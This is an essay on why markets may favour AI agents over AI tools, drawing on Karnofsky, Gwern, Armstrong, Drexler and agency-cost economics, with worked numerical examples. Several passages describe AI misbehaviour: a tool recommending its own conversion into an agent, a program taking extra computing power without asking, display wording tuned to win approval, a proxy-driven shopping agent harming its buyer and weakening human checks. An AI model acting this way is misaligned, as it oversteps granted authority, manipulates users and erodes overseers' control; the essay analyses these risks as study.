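# Why markets reward AI agents over AI tools, and the agency problems that follow

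## Tools, agents and the cost of acting through others

An AI tool computes an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who then decides and acts. An AI agent carries out actions towards a goal, with little or no approval of the individual steps. Suppose a woman wants a new phone for under 400 euros. She can ask a tool for the best offers. It searches the shops, compares prices, delivery times and warranties, and shows her five offers, and she picks one and pays. Or she can tell an agent to buy the phone, and it also chooses the offer and pays for her. The search and comparison may be identical, down to the code, and only the last step differs. If she takes that step herself, she has a chance to notice, for example, that the cheapest shop gives no address for returns.

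Writers on AI safety have argued since about 2011 over how much that last step matters. By then, economists had spent decades studying a related problem, the cost of getting things done through other people. The debate about AI agents draws on both literatures, but the word "agent" has a different meaning in each.

### Karnofsky's distinction

The usual definitions of tool and agent AI go back to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that expected AI to become far more intelligent than people and wanted to work out in advance how to make it friendly. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He published the essay on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012, but had discussed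 the idea in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute.

His example was Google Maps. The program works out several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. The driver can follow it, ignore it or change the settings.

In Karnofsky's general version, tools and agents begin with the same calculation. Given a data set D, they find the action A that maximises a parameter P. For a route planner, D is the map and the traffic, A is a route, and P is a score that rises as the journey gets shorter. A tool then shows the user A, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well, while an agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can replace either step with the other. Karnofsky believed this was possible for most or all software of his day. IBM's Watson,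 for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

Karnofsky concluded from this that there was no reason to expect Google Maps to deceive drivers deliberately. It may misread a question and rank a bad route first, but it does not work to maximise a "utility", a single number that measures how well things are going by its own standards, so tricking the driver would serve no goal. He also distinguished a tool, which needs no confinement, from an "oracle", a hypothetical AI with aims of its own that its makers confine to answering questions.

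The weak point of Karnofsky's tool is its display, because a summary has to leave things out. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mainly replies to Karnofsky that buyers will prefer agents anyway, but it also cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that a plan's summary may omit the drawback people would care about most, or show the plan in its most attractive light. The danger grows if designers score summaries by how users react to them. A program that chooses its wording for its effect on the reader is already acting on the world. Karnofsky's tool avoids this problem only as long as its makers design the display to inform users and do not tune it to win their approval.

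Karnofsky (2016) later put less weight on the distinction between tools and agents. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy, he noted that he had not seen AI researchers use the argument. He also thought that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. And deep learning made it very hard to see how a program had reached its answer, which is awkward for a tool whose purpose is to show its calculation. He did not rule out the tool approach, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible than he once had.

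### Three meanings of "agent"

The disagreement is partly about what "agent" means. In the loosest sense, an agent is anything that acts without waiting for someone to press a button. A program that backs up a disk every night qualifies, but a spreadsheet doesn't, because it does nothing until someone types into it. In law and commerce, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, as an estate agent does for the seller of a house. In much of AI theory, an agent is something with its own goals, which it would pursue whether or not anyone had asked it to.

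Something can act without prompting, act on another's behalf or have goals of its own without doing all three. Automated trading software buys and sells without prompting on behalf of the firm that runs it, but the firm does not expect or want it to have its own goals. A cat has goals but does not act on anyone's behalf. The estate agent is unusual in meeting all three descriptions, as are most of the people economists study as agents.

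Karnofsky's formula defines an agent by execution, so it covers things that act. His prose goes further, describing an agent as taking actions in order to maximise a utility, which is close to having goals of its own. The difference matters to both sides of the debate. Evidence that customers like software that pays their bills is not evidence that they would like software with its own goals, and worries about such software do not automatically apply to every program that pays a bill. The system that bought the phone acts for the buyer. Whether it also has its own goals depends on how its makers built and trained it, and we can't tell that from the fact that the parcel arrived.

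### Cases near the line

A route planner with a million users is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it displays routes and every driver is free to ignore them. Yet people ask for directions in order to follow them, as Gwern remarks, and when enough people do, the program's output changes the traffic that the program measures. If it sends each driver down the road that is quickest for that driver alone, everyone can end up slower, even though each driver approved only their own route and not the resulting congestion. In Braess's paradox, the best-known case, opening a new road can lengthen every journey. Critics in many places, especially Los Angeles, accuse Google Maps and Waze of making local driving worse in roughly this way.

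A coding assistant that shows each change and waits for the user to click "accept" is also nominally a tool. But if its user clicks "accept" forty times an hour without reading, every change takes effect exactly as the program computed it, only slightly later. A colleague with the same program might read every line and reject a fifth of them. A definition based only on the software would classify both cases the same way. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 LessWrong post, suspected that the labels really describe the person using the system. The reply was that the concepts are clear at the extremes and muddled in the middle. Gwern expects users to check a tool's answers less the more they trust it, so the careful colleague may also come to accept changes without reading them.

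A trading program with narrow limits is hard to classify for the opposite reason. It trades without anyone's approval, which makes it an agent, but its owner may restrict it to two stocks, cap its position and forbid trading after the close. These limits make its behavior easier to predict than the effects of many tools. It can still do harm. Gwern mentions the debacle at the trading firm Knight Capital and observes that when such a system goes wrong, people can struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

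These cases differ in autonomy, meaning how much a system may do before a person must approve or intervene. Autonomy depends on both the range of actions open to the system and how long it may work unsupervised, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. In the phone errand, an intermediate version could fill the basket and leave the payment to the buyer. Another could buy from shops on her list and ask about any other, or buy anything under the limit and tell her while she can still cancel.

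In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, terms they present as their own rather than as established vocabulary. The terms fit the errand well enough. "This shop will deliver by Thursday" is a prediction, "buy from this shop" is a recommendation, choosing the shop is a decision, and paying is execution. The buyer can delegate only the prediction, or everything except the payment.

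Owners also give their systems more autonomy over time. Karnofsky allowed for this in 2012 with a tool that would start by proposing what further data to collect, and whose operators could drop particular steps of human review once they had seen those steps work as intended. A system administrator, commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described doing the same with ordinary software, first writing something that answers a question and then, once it answers reliably, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator added that learning to do this without a mess had taken long experience and many errors, and that surprises still came.

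### What it costs to act through someone else

In economics, an agent is someone who acts for another. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people, the principals, engage another person, the agent, to perform some service on their behalf and delegate some authority to decide. Jensen and Meckling wanted to explain how managers treat shareholders' money, and their article opens with Adam Smith's complaint of 1776 that company directors watch over other people's money less carefully than partners watch over their own. But they thought the problem was quite general, and wrote that it also occurs in universities, government offices, unions and the real estate market.

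They start from the premise that if principal and agent each try to do as well as they can for themselves, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. In an invented example, an owner asks an estate agent to sell her house for a 2 per cent commission. An offer of 400,000 euros comes in the first week, and another month of viewings would bring 410,000. Waiting would earn the owner another 9,800 euros after commission, but it would earn the agent only another 200 euros for several evenings' work, so the agent recommends the first offer.

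The owner would object if she knew what the agent knows and saw what the agent does. Economists call it hidden information when the agent knows something the principal does not, such as what similar houses in the street have sold for or how keen the callers sounded. They call it hidden action when the principal cannot see what the agent does. The owner cannot tell whether the agent rang back the couple who came on Saturday, or how hard the agent haggled with them. These gaps and the difference in aims make up the principal-agent problem.

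Jensen and Meckling add up its cost in three parts, which they call agency costs:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line. They include budgets, pay schemes and operating rules as well as plain observation. The owner might pay 500 euros for an independent valuation.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to make sure that the principal gets compensation for bad conduct. The estate agent might pay 300 euros for insurance that reimburses misled clients.
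- The residual loss is the money value of the harm that the principal suffers even so, because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones that would serve her best.

Suppose that, once the valuation is available, the agent holds out for 406,000 euros. A perfectly loyal agent would have sold for 4,000 more, of which the owner would have kept 3,920 after commission. Agency costs are then 500 + 300 + 3,920 = 4,720 euros. Without the valuation and insurance, the owner would have lost the full 9,800, so the 800 euros spent on them were worthwhile. The owner would do better to accept the remaining loss than to hire a second valuer who charged 1,000 euros and added 600 to the price.

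Jensen and Meckling measure the residual loss after both sides have chosen the best amounts of monitoring and bonding. These are the levels of spending on monitoring, M, and bonding, B, that minimize M + B + R(M, B), where R is the residual loss and falls as M and B rise. Some residual loss usually remains at that minimum.

Hiring the agent may still have been the right choice even if total agency costs are positive. An owner who sells the house herself has no agency costs but may get only 390,000 euros for it. Jensen and Meckling similarly argue that managers' failure to maximise a firm's value is perfectly consistent with efficiency.

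Agency rent is what an agent earns above the least it would accept, because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Suppose the estate agent already knows a family that wants a house in this street. The sale would take a few days, and the agent would do it for 3,000 euros. The owner, who expects it to take months of effort, agrees to a commission of about 8,000. The difference of about 5,000 euros is rent, which the agent gets by not telling the owner about the family. Moral hazard is the temptation to act against another party's interest when that party cannot see what you do. Once the owner has signed an exclusive six-month contract, the agent can skip the Sunday viewings and report that nobody came. Rent transfers money from the owner to the agent, whereas skipping viewings may lose the owner a buyer and gain the agent only some free time.

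The woman buying a phone faces a similar trade-off. If the system shows her five offers, she spends an evening reading them and chooses for herself. If it buys the phone for her, she saves the evening, but she may spend part of it checking the order or end up with a phone she would not have chosen. Jensen and Meckling wrote about people, who have fees to lose and interests of their own, so their work doesn't settle how large agency costs become when the agent is a machine. They also found agency costs at every level of an organisation. If the woman is buying the phone for her employer, she is already acting as an agent when the system acts for her.

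## The argument that agents will out-compete tools

Karnofsky's tool AI protects people only if they keep using it. When an AI agent does the same job faster or better, a buyer who stays with the tool gives up that speed or quality, and a company that stays with it may lose business to one that switches. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned this into a general argument against relying on tools in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs." The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for the pressure on the people who build and buy AI tools.

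Gwern starts from demand. An investor who asks which share to buy for the next few microseconds wants the profit and has no use for the advice as such. He grants that laws, fear of rare disasters and worry about many copies failing at once may slow the adoption of agents. Still, he expects buyers to prefer them unless they are considerably worse than tools. His case rests on three premises, each with an obvious objection:

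| | Premise | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human step limits how fast a process can run. | The step may prevent losses larger than the time it costs. |
| 2 | Acting improves thinking, so agents will also be more intelligent. | Most of what current models know comes from predicting fixed data, and a tool can suggest what to examine next. |
| 3 | An agent can always behave as a tool, so it can never do worse. | This holds only if the agent can tell when to hold back and pursues what the user values. |

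If only premise 1 were true, tools would remain competitive where speed matters little, but premise 2 would make them inferior even there.

### Premise 1: the human step limits speed

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. Suppose a person's check takes a share h of the original time, and a machine does everything else k times faster. The whole process then runs S times as fast, where

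S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

However large k becomes, S never exceeds 1/h.

Gwern thinks the case for removing people strengthens as AI improves, and that it may justify using an AI that is inferior in many other respects. The reason is that time spent on human checks limits how much a faster machine can speed up a job. For example, suppose a ten-hour job includes two hours for a person to check the work. If a machine does the other eight hours' work ten times faster, the job takes 2.8 hours with the check and 0.8 hours without it, so dropping the check makes the job 3.5 times faster. If the machine works a hundred times faster, the job takes 2.08 hours with the check and about five minutes without it, so dropping the check makes the job 26 times faster.

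His main example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in a firm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the firm's speed, which leaves it at a severe disadvantage against rivals that have removed the person. He finds the Knight Capital debacle unsurprising because no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop.

Another example, which concerns quality more than speed, is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to programs and added a good deal by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just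 a misclick. People now mostly prepare openings in advance. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, adds that choosing between engines is worthwhile again because Stockfish and AlphaZero work on quite different principles, but that a program now makes the choice.

Chess suits the argument unusually well because its rules state exactly what counts as winning, so nobody has to check whether the program is pursuing the right goal, and the worst outcome is a lost game. An architect's client may not know what she wants until she sees a drawing she dislikes, so even a better program would not make her feedback redundant.

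Gwern also points to flying, where human error now causes the vast majority of accidents, and he doubts that pilots still make flights safer on balance. Accident records cannot show whether he is right, because they include the crashes pilots caused but not the ones they prevented.

A check is worth its time if the mistakes it catches would cost more than the check does. In the ten-hour job, suppose an hour is worth 60 euros, so the two-hour check costs 120. Suppose also that the machine makes a serious mistake in one job out of 50, each mistake costs 10,000 euros, and the checker catches three out of four. The check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.75 × 10,000 = 150 euros per job, and the firm should keep it. If mistakes become half as common, the check saves only 75 euros and the firm does better without it. But a firm that trusts a better machine may also give it bigger jobs. If each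 of those rarer mistakes costs 30,000 euros, the check saves 225 euros and is worth keeping again.

Checking the work also doesn't always delay it. Amdahl's law applies when a process has to wait for its slowest step. Five reviewers can check five jobs at once, which raises the wage bill but not the waiting time. A firm can also review only a sample, or let the agent act and reverse its mistakes afterwards. These methods help a great deal with insurance claims, but they don't help a firm that trades in microseconds.

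Gwern would reply that human checks get worse with use. People who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it, like drivers who always follow satellite navigation. Growth also makes it harder to find enough checkers. The US Air Force has found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and Gwern sees signs that the pressure of operations is leading overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them. If the checker in the example comes to catch only half the mistakes, the original check saves 100 euros but costs 120.

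In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) accepts the point about speed for what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, but rejects it for strategic ones. A government may take years to revise a nuclear strategy that provides for a very fast response. Drexler argues that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that choosing among them need not take long. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority. His distinction limits premise 1 to work in which each decision is urgent, though a company can make many urgent decisions under a strategy that its board reviews once a year.

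### Premise 2: acting improves thinking

Gwern gives this premise more weight than the economic one. The simplest tool performs a fixed computation on the data it gets and displays an answer. An agent can select the examples it learns from, decide how long to compute, design experiments, and consult databases or other programs. Gwern collects research on such choices at every level, down to the design of the neural network itself.

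The choice of data is the easiest to see. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, above which a battery fails.

1. A passive learner receives results from batteries that someone tested at random temperatures. The threshold lies between the hottest battery that worked and the coolest that failed. To narrow that gap to about one degree takes roughly 200 tests, most of them far from the threshold and so almost useless.
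2. An active learner asks for a test at 50 degrees. If the battery works, the threshold must be higher, so the next test is at 75.
3. Each result halves the remaining range. After seven tests the range is 100/2⁷, or about 0.8 degrees.

To narrow the range to a tenth of a degree, the passive learner needs about 2,000 tests and the active one needs ten. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε for the passive learner and to log(1/ε) for the active one. Gwern cites results of this form for simple problems. With noisy measurements or many variables, the active learner's advantage can be much smaller.

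Agents can also out-compete tools by choosing how long to compute. Suppose a system faces 100 questions, of which 90 need one step of computation and 10 need 20 steps.

1. A system that spends the same number of steps on every question must spend 20 on each to solve them all, or 2,000 steps in total.
2. An adaptive system checks after each step whether its answer is good enough, and stops if it is. It needs 90 + 200 = 290 steps.
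3. To make it stop, its designers charge it a small cost per step during training. Without that cost, a system trained only to reduce its errors would compute for as long as it could on every question.

Gwern's best-known example of learning through action is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, reached positions that those games did not contain, and became better than any person. A program that learns only from records of human games can have odd gaps. For example, Go players know that playing out certain sequences, called ladders, is hopeless, so the records contain few of them, and the program may respond badly when one appears.

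Much of Gwern's evidence shows that selection is useful, but selection helps tools as well as agents. In the battery case, a program could display "test at 50 degrees next" and leave the testing to a technician, who would have to approve seven steps. The tool Karnofsky described in 2012 could already propose what data to collect. Adaptive computation involves too many steps for a person to approve, but they don't need approval because nothing happens outside the computer until the answer appears. A route planner that searches longer for a difficult route is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Gwern uses "action" more broadly, and even counts attention, by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. His examples favor agents over tools only when learning takes more actions in the world than people could approve, as when a robot arm has to try thousands of grips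 before one works.

A developer can train a program by letting it act and then sell a version that only gives advice. For example, AlphaGo could suggest moves to a human player. So even if acting turned out to be the best way to train an AI, buyers would not necessarily have to let it act for them.

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that models gain most of their ability by acting, even during training. He compares GPT models to a forklift, which lets a person lift more than a champion weightlifter but has no plans for the load. The models learn by predicting how a text continues, and many problems take that form. For example, a model that could read a year of physics papers and predict the next one would know a lot of physics. In the comments, Barak estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind an agent built on such a model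 would go to prediction and the rest to later adjustments. He argued that a developer who wants trillions of training steps cannot wait for the model to act and collect a reward at each one.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023) supports him on this, stating that large language models (LLMs) had shown that systems can gain extensive knowledge and skills with little or no learning through action. Proposals for AI without agency depend on this being possible.

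Barak does not dispute premise 1. He accepts that people can build useful agents, and he does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. A critic in the comments agreed with him that prediction yields mostly intelligence without agency, but added that such a model is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do it. The critic's example was AutoGPT, which let a language model act on its own output. Share of computation also doesn't measure share of value, because the last 0.1 per cent of computation might turn a model that only continues texts into a product that people pay for.

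The models of 2025 and 2026 support more of premise 2 than the ones Barak described. Developers now train "reasoning" models by reinforcement learning, often by rewarding correct final answers. These models write out intermediate steps and tend to write more of them for harder problems, which is the adaptive computation that Gwern described. Models that use tools also search the web or run code, then use the result to choose the next query. Developers now use far more computation for this training than they did in 2023, so the 99.9 per cent figure is out of date, but they still start with a model trained on a vast amount of text.

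Such models can now complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The trend does not isolate the effect of learning by acting, because the newer models also had better data and more computation of every kind. A cleaner test would train two copies of one pretrained model with the same additional computation, one on more prediction and the other by reinforcement learning, and compare their answers to questions where neither can act.

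### Premise 3: an agent can always behave as a tool

Gwern presents this as a "trivial proof". An agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, and it is then a tool. Let T be the set of things a tool can do and A the set of things an agent can do. Since A contains everything in T, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in T:

max V(a) over A ≥ max V(a) over T,

where V(a) is the value of option a to the user. The inequality is correct, but it compares the best options, and a real system may not choose the best one.

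Gwern acknowledges that an agent has to learn when acting helps. It needs enough data to discover when it should hold back, and enough time afterwards for the benefits to outweigh the losses from its experiments. For example, a shopping agent might order three wrong phones before it learns to ask first, and the buyer would have to return them.

The agent also has to maximise V itself, not a proxy for it. Suppose the woman's shopping agent scores itself by how far below 400 euros it pays. It can show her the offers, from which she would pick a phone at 360 euros that leaves her 100 euros better off, counting everything she cares about. It can buy the same phone for her, which leaves her 110 euros better off because she saves an evening. Or it can pay 250 euros for a refurbished phone from a shop with no address for returns, which leaves her 50 euros worse off. The last option scores highest.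 A tool with the same faulty score would also rank that phone first, but she might notice the missing address before buying. In this case, the agent's larger set of options leaves her 150 euros worse off than if it could only show her the offers.

The argument also assumes that an agent's extra options have no drawbacks. An agent that holds a bank card is a target for thieves even when it is only answering questions, and its owner may pay for monitoring and insurance, the agency costs that Jensen and Meckling described. The argument further assumes that the agent and the tool are otherwise equal, but a developer on a fixed budget who pays to train a system to act has less left to improve its answers. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train, though he expects them to come out ahead eventually.

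Even when every assumption holds, the inequality allows agents and tools to be equally intelligent. Gwern acknowledges that a reader might accept the proof and still believe that they will be.

### The tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough tool might itself propose becoming an agent. When someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, such as money, energy and influence, those resources include the AI, which may be better at the work than any of the others. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the more capable the AI, the better this plan becomes. The plan could do this indirectly, by recommending that the software be copied into another design or by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

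A shopkeeper might ask an AI program for a plan to double her online sales. She could hire a marketing manager for 50,000 euros a year, or she could let the program adjust her prices and advertisements every hour for a fraction of that. A competent plan would have to include the second option.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on afterwards, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits how long the tool runs but not what the plan contains. The commenter still disagreed, pointing out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu. But Google Maps searches only among roads, while Armstrong's argument applies only to a tool that considers plans of every kind and has some knowledge of its own abilities.

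Another commenter complained that the hypotheticals were vague, and argued that future tools will probably descend from earlier ones that did not turn themselves into agents, so anyone who expects that to change should explain what would cause it. Armstrong agreed that it was an open question how far his toy example applied to the real world. In 2014 it was hard to name a program that could suggest such a broad range of plans. A current chatbot can, and a user who asks it how to deal with routine emails may well be told to automate them. In that form, Armstrong's argument works without assuming that the tool has a hidden motive. The tool gives ordinary business advice that the shopkeeper can reject, so the outcome depends on how much she would gain by accepting it.

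Nick Bostrom, in a passage from *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, worried that a powerful program might act before anyone sees its plan. While working out how to search for an answer, the program might find that more computing power would help, and it could obtain that power without asking if nothing prevented it. Developers can limit what a program can reach during its search, but the limits may also make it less useful.

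### Many services, or one agent

Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a particular kind of task. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time, unlike an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services", because the services together would cover everything a general agent could do, including developing new services.

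Drexler used medical research to show the difference. Developers could tell a single, very capable agent to cure cancer, but they would then have to worry about what it might do to obtain laboratories or test subjects. They could instead divide the work, as people already do, among systems that model cells, design experiments, run them, compare proposals and criticise the results. They could test each system separately and set some to look for faults in others. People would still make the decisions about funding and patients, and the law requires them to oversee such work anyway. Drexler concluded that self-modifying general agents offer "no compelling value", since buyers want the services and can get them with less risk.

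Drexler's and Gwern's arguments conflict less than they first appear to. A program that buys one phone for under 400 euros and then stops is an agent by Karnofsky's definition and also one of Drexler's bounded services. Drexler accepts agents of that kind but objects to putting every ability into one system with lasting goals of its own. Gwern's point about the speed of human approval gives a buyer no reason to want such a system.

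Drexler warned that coupled services could still behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people may deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. He also thought someone would probably build general agents, despite their low practical value, because so many people dream of doing so.

In 2023 he acknowledged that language models had weakened part of his case. He had imagined specialised systems, but a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This greatly weakened his claim that a general agent would be much more complex to build than a set of services, though he thought the claim still had some force. He still saw companies adapting general models to particular tasks, and he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable organisation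 of task-focused agents. But general agents had turned out to be more directly achievable than he had thought.

### Agents can spread without replacing tools

Companies have decided to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects announcements from 2025. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" within the year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to what it called the age of AI agents, and Google presented an agent that can learn a task from one demonstration. The supplement attributes the companies' decision to business sense, because users want agents and investors are excited about them.

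These announcements count against Karnofsky's 2012 prediction, which *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* singles out as relatively concrete. He wrote that a tool ought to be the default picture of how AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, would work. But companies also announce products that few people go on to use, and a product can sell well without driving out the alternatives. To show that agents displace tools, one would need to find buyers who could use either for the same task and who keep choosing the agent after accounting for its mistakes and the supervision it needs. Measurements of what agents deliver to firms are more direct evidence of this than product launches.

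Most software has stayed passive. For decades, no program that acted without prompting replaced the spreadsheet or the word processor. One reason is surely that software could not do much by itself, a limit that is disappearing. A more lasting reason is that people often decide what they want as they work. Someone building a budget in a spreadsheet, for example, may have no finished goal to hand over at the start. Chess players have had programs far stronger than themselves for many years, and they use them to study their games but still play the games themselves.

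In other areas, agents have already displaced tools. Trading firms that compete on microseconds cannot go back to human approval. Gwern reports that YouTube's recommender used to predict which video a user would watch next, and that YouTube replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still chose what to watch, so the interface was still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but the system behind it had learned to steer their choices.

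A supplier can also sell both forms. If the same model can either display a plan or carry it out, as Karnofsky believed most software could, the tool becomes a setting in the agent. The woman with the phone may let the system buy her printer ink but insist on choosing the phone herself.

Agents can take over from tools without being worth more. In the ten-hour job, the check cost 120 euros and prevented losses of 150 euros, so it was worth keeping overall. But suppose the losses fall on the firm's customers, who cannot tell which firms check their work. A firm that drops the check then saves 120 euros per job and can undercut the others, even though the firm and its customers are together 30 euros worse off per job.

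## How much autonomy adds to output, and who gains

A firm can profit from an AI agent while its customers lose more than the firm gains, so measuring the value of autonomy requires adding up everyone's income. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) does this in a model of knowledge work, such as customer support or contract drafting. It compares an AI agent, which can work alone, with an AI tool, which knows just as much but may only advise people.

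### Why experts work behind other people

The model builds on an idea that the economist Luis Garicano introduced in 2000 to explain why organisations have hierarchies. Each problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody knows it in advance. A person with knowledge z solves every problem easier than z, so z is also the share of problems she solves. Only solved problems produce output, one unit each.

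Someone who is stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague. Each question costs the colleague a share h of the time that a whole case takes, even if the colleague doesn't know the answer either. A worker with knowledge z asks about a share 1 − z of her cases, so one helper has time for

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. Suppose the workers at a tax advice office solve half their problems, the helper solves 90 per cent, and each question takes up a quarter of a case's time.

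1. Each worker asks about half her cases and so uses 0.5 × 0.25 = 1/8 of the helper's time. The helper can serve eight workers.
2. The helper can solve everything the workers can and more, so the team solves 90 per cent of its eight cases, or 7.2.
3. Nine people produce 7.2 units, which is 0.80 each. If they all worked alone, they would produce 8 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 4.9 units, or about 0.54 each.

The team does better because the helper spends no time on easy cases. In the model, competition therefore turns less knowledgeable people into workers and more knowledgeable people into helpers. The best helpers team up with the best workers, who ask for help less often and so allow larger teams. How a team divides its output depends on how scarce each kind of person is. If each worker in the tax office earns 0.60 and the helper earns the remaining 2.40, all nine earn more than they would alone.

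### Adding machines to the team

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI turns computing power into machines that all have the same knowledge. An autonomous machine can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do, including handling cases alone, while an advisory machine can only answer workers' questions. Whether the machines are autonomous or advisory, there are more of them than people have time to work with, and more cases than people and machines together can handle.

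These two assumptions determine a machine's rent. When machines are autonomous, there are always some working alone, so the rent equals what a machine produces by itself. If machines may only advise, some stand idle. Their owners would accept any price, so competition pushes the rent to zero.

Now give the tax office ten machines. Either they solve half the problems, like the workers, or they solve 90 per cent, like the helper. Ide and Talamàs's formulas for wages and rent then give these incomes:

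| | Each worker | Helper | Owners of the machines | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.60 | 2.40 | – | 7.2 |
| AI solves 50%, only advises | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0 | 7.2 |
| AI solves 50%, works alone | 0.50 | 3.20 | 5.0 | 12.2 |
| AI solves 90%, only advises | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 8.1 |
| AI solves 90%, works alone | 0.79 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 16.2 |

If the machines solve half the problems and can only advise, their advice adds nothing to what the workers already know, so nothing changes. If they can work alone, each produces 0.5 and rents for 0.5. The helper could replace the eight workers with eight machines at that price, so the workers can no longer ask for 0.60. The helper keeps 7.2 − 4 = 3.2. Total output rises by five units because ten machines that would otherwise stand idle are now working.

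If the machines solve 90 per cent of the problems but can only advise, one of them advises all eight workers for free. Each worker then solves 90 per cent of her cases and keeps the full 0.90 units. The human helper can't charge for advice that the machine gives for free, and goes back to working alone. If the machines can also work alone, the one advising the workers could produce 0.9 units by itself, so the workers have to pay its owner that much. This comes to about 0.11 each and leaves them with 0.79.

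Ide and Talamàs prove three general results for populations with a whole range of knowledge:

- Total output is strictly lower when AI may only advise, because some computing power stands idle.
- The least knowledgeable people do at least as well with advisory AI as with autonomous AI or no AI. They do strictly better once the AI solves a larger share of problems than the lowest wage before AI. Below that level, nobody uses it as an adviser.
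- The most knowledgeable people earn more with autonomous AI, which does routine work for them and does not just compete with them as an adviser.

The last two rows of the table don't show the third result, because the helper there is no better than the machine. Suppose the helper solved 95 per cent of problems instead. With enough autonomous machines that solve 90 per cent, she could oversee 40, since each would take up 1/40 of her time. She and the machines would together solve 38 cases, and she would keep 2 after paying 36 in rent. If the machines could only advise, she would do best to work alone and earn 0.95.

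The first result follows almost directly from the setup, because forbidding a machine to work alone removes an option and adds none, as in Gwern's "trivial proof". Ide and Talamàs's main addition is to show who receives the extra output. They leave estimating its size in a real economy to future research. In the tax office, its size depends on the number of machines. With 20 machines that solve half the problems, autonomy would add ten units instead of five.

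### Basic and advanced AI

Whether autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people depends on which human jobs it can do. Ide and Talamàs call the AI "basic" if it knows as much as people who were workers before AI arrived, and "advanced" if it knows as much as those who were helpers.

Basic AI does routine work cheaply but needs help, so the most knowledgeable human workers move up to provide it. The people who remain workers get worse help than before, because the best experts now oversee machines. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banking, where researchers found that junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors used to share in.

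Advanced AI has the opposite effect. It offers expert help at a low price, which benefits people at the bottom of the knowledge scale but moves the least knowledgeable helpers down to routine work. People at both ends of the scale gain, while those in the middle lose. With either kind of AI, people who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, but total income from work rises.

The same program can be basic in one country and advanced in another, because helpers need more knowledge where workers are more educated or communications are better. In *当 AI 越来越聪明* ("As AI gets smarter and smarter"), a discussion paper from ShanghaiTech University, 杨, 陈 and 姜 (2026) calculated how the model's economy develops as AI becomes more capable. They found that wage inequality may widen while AI is basic, and that it widens more slowly once AI can give good advice.

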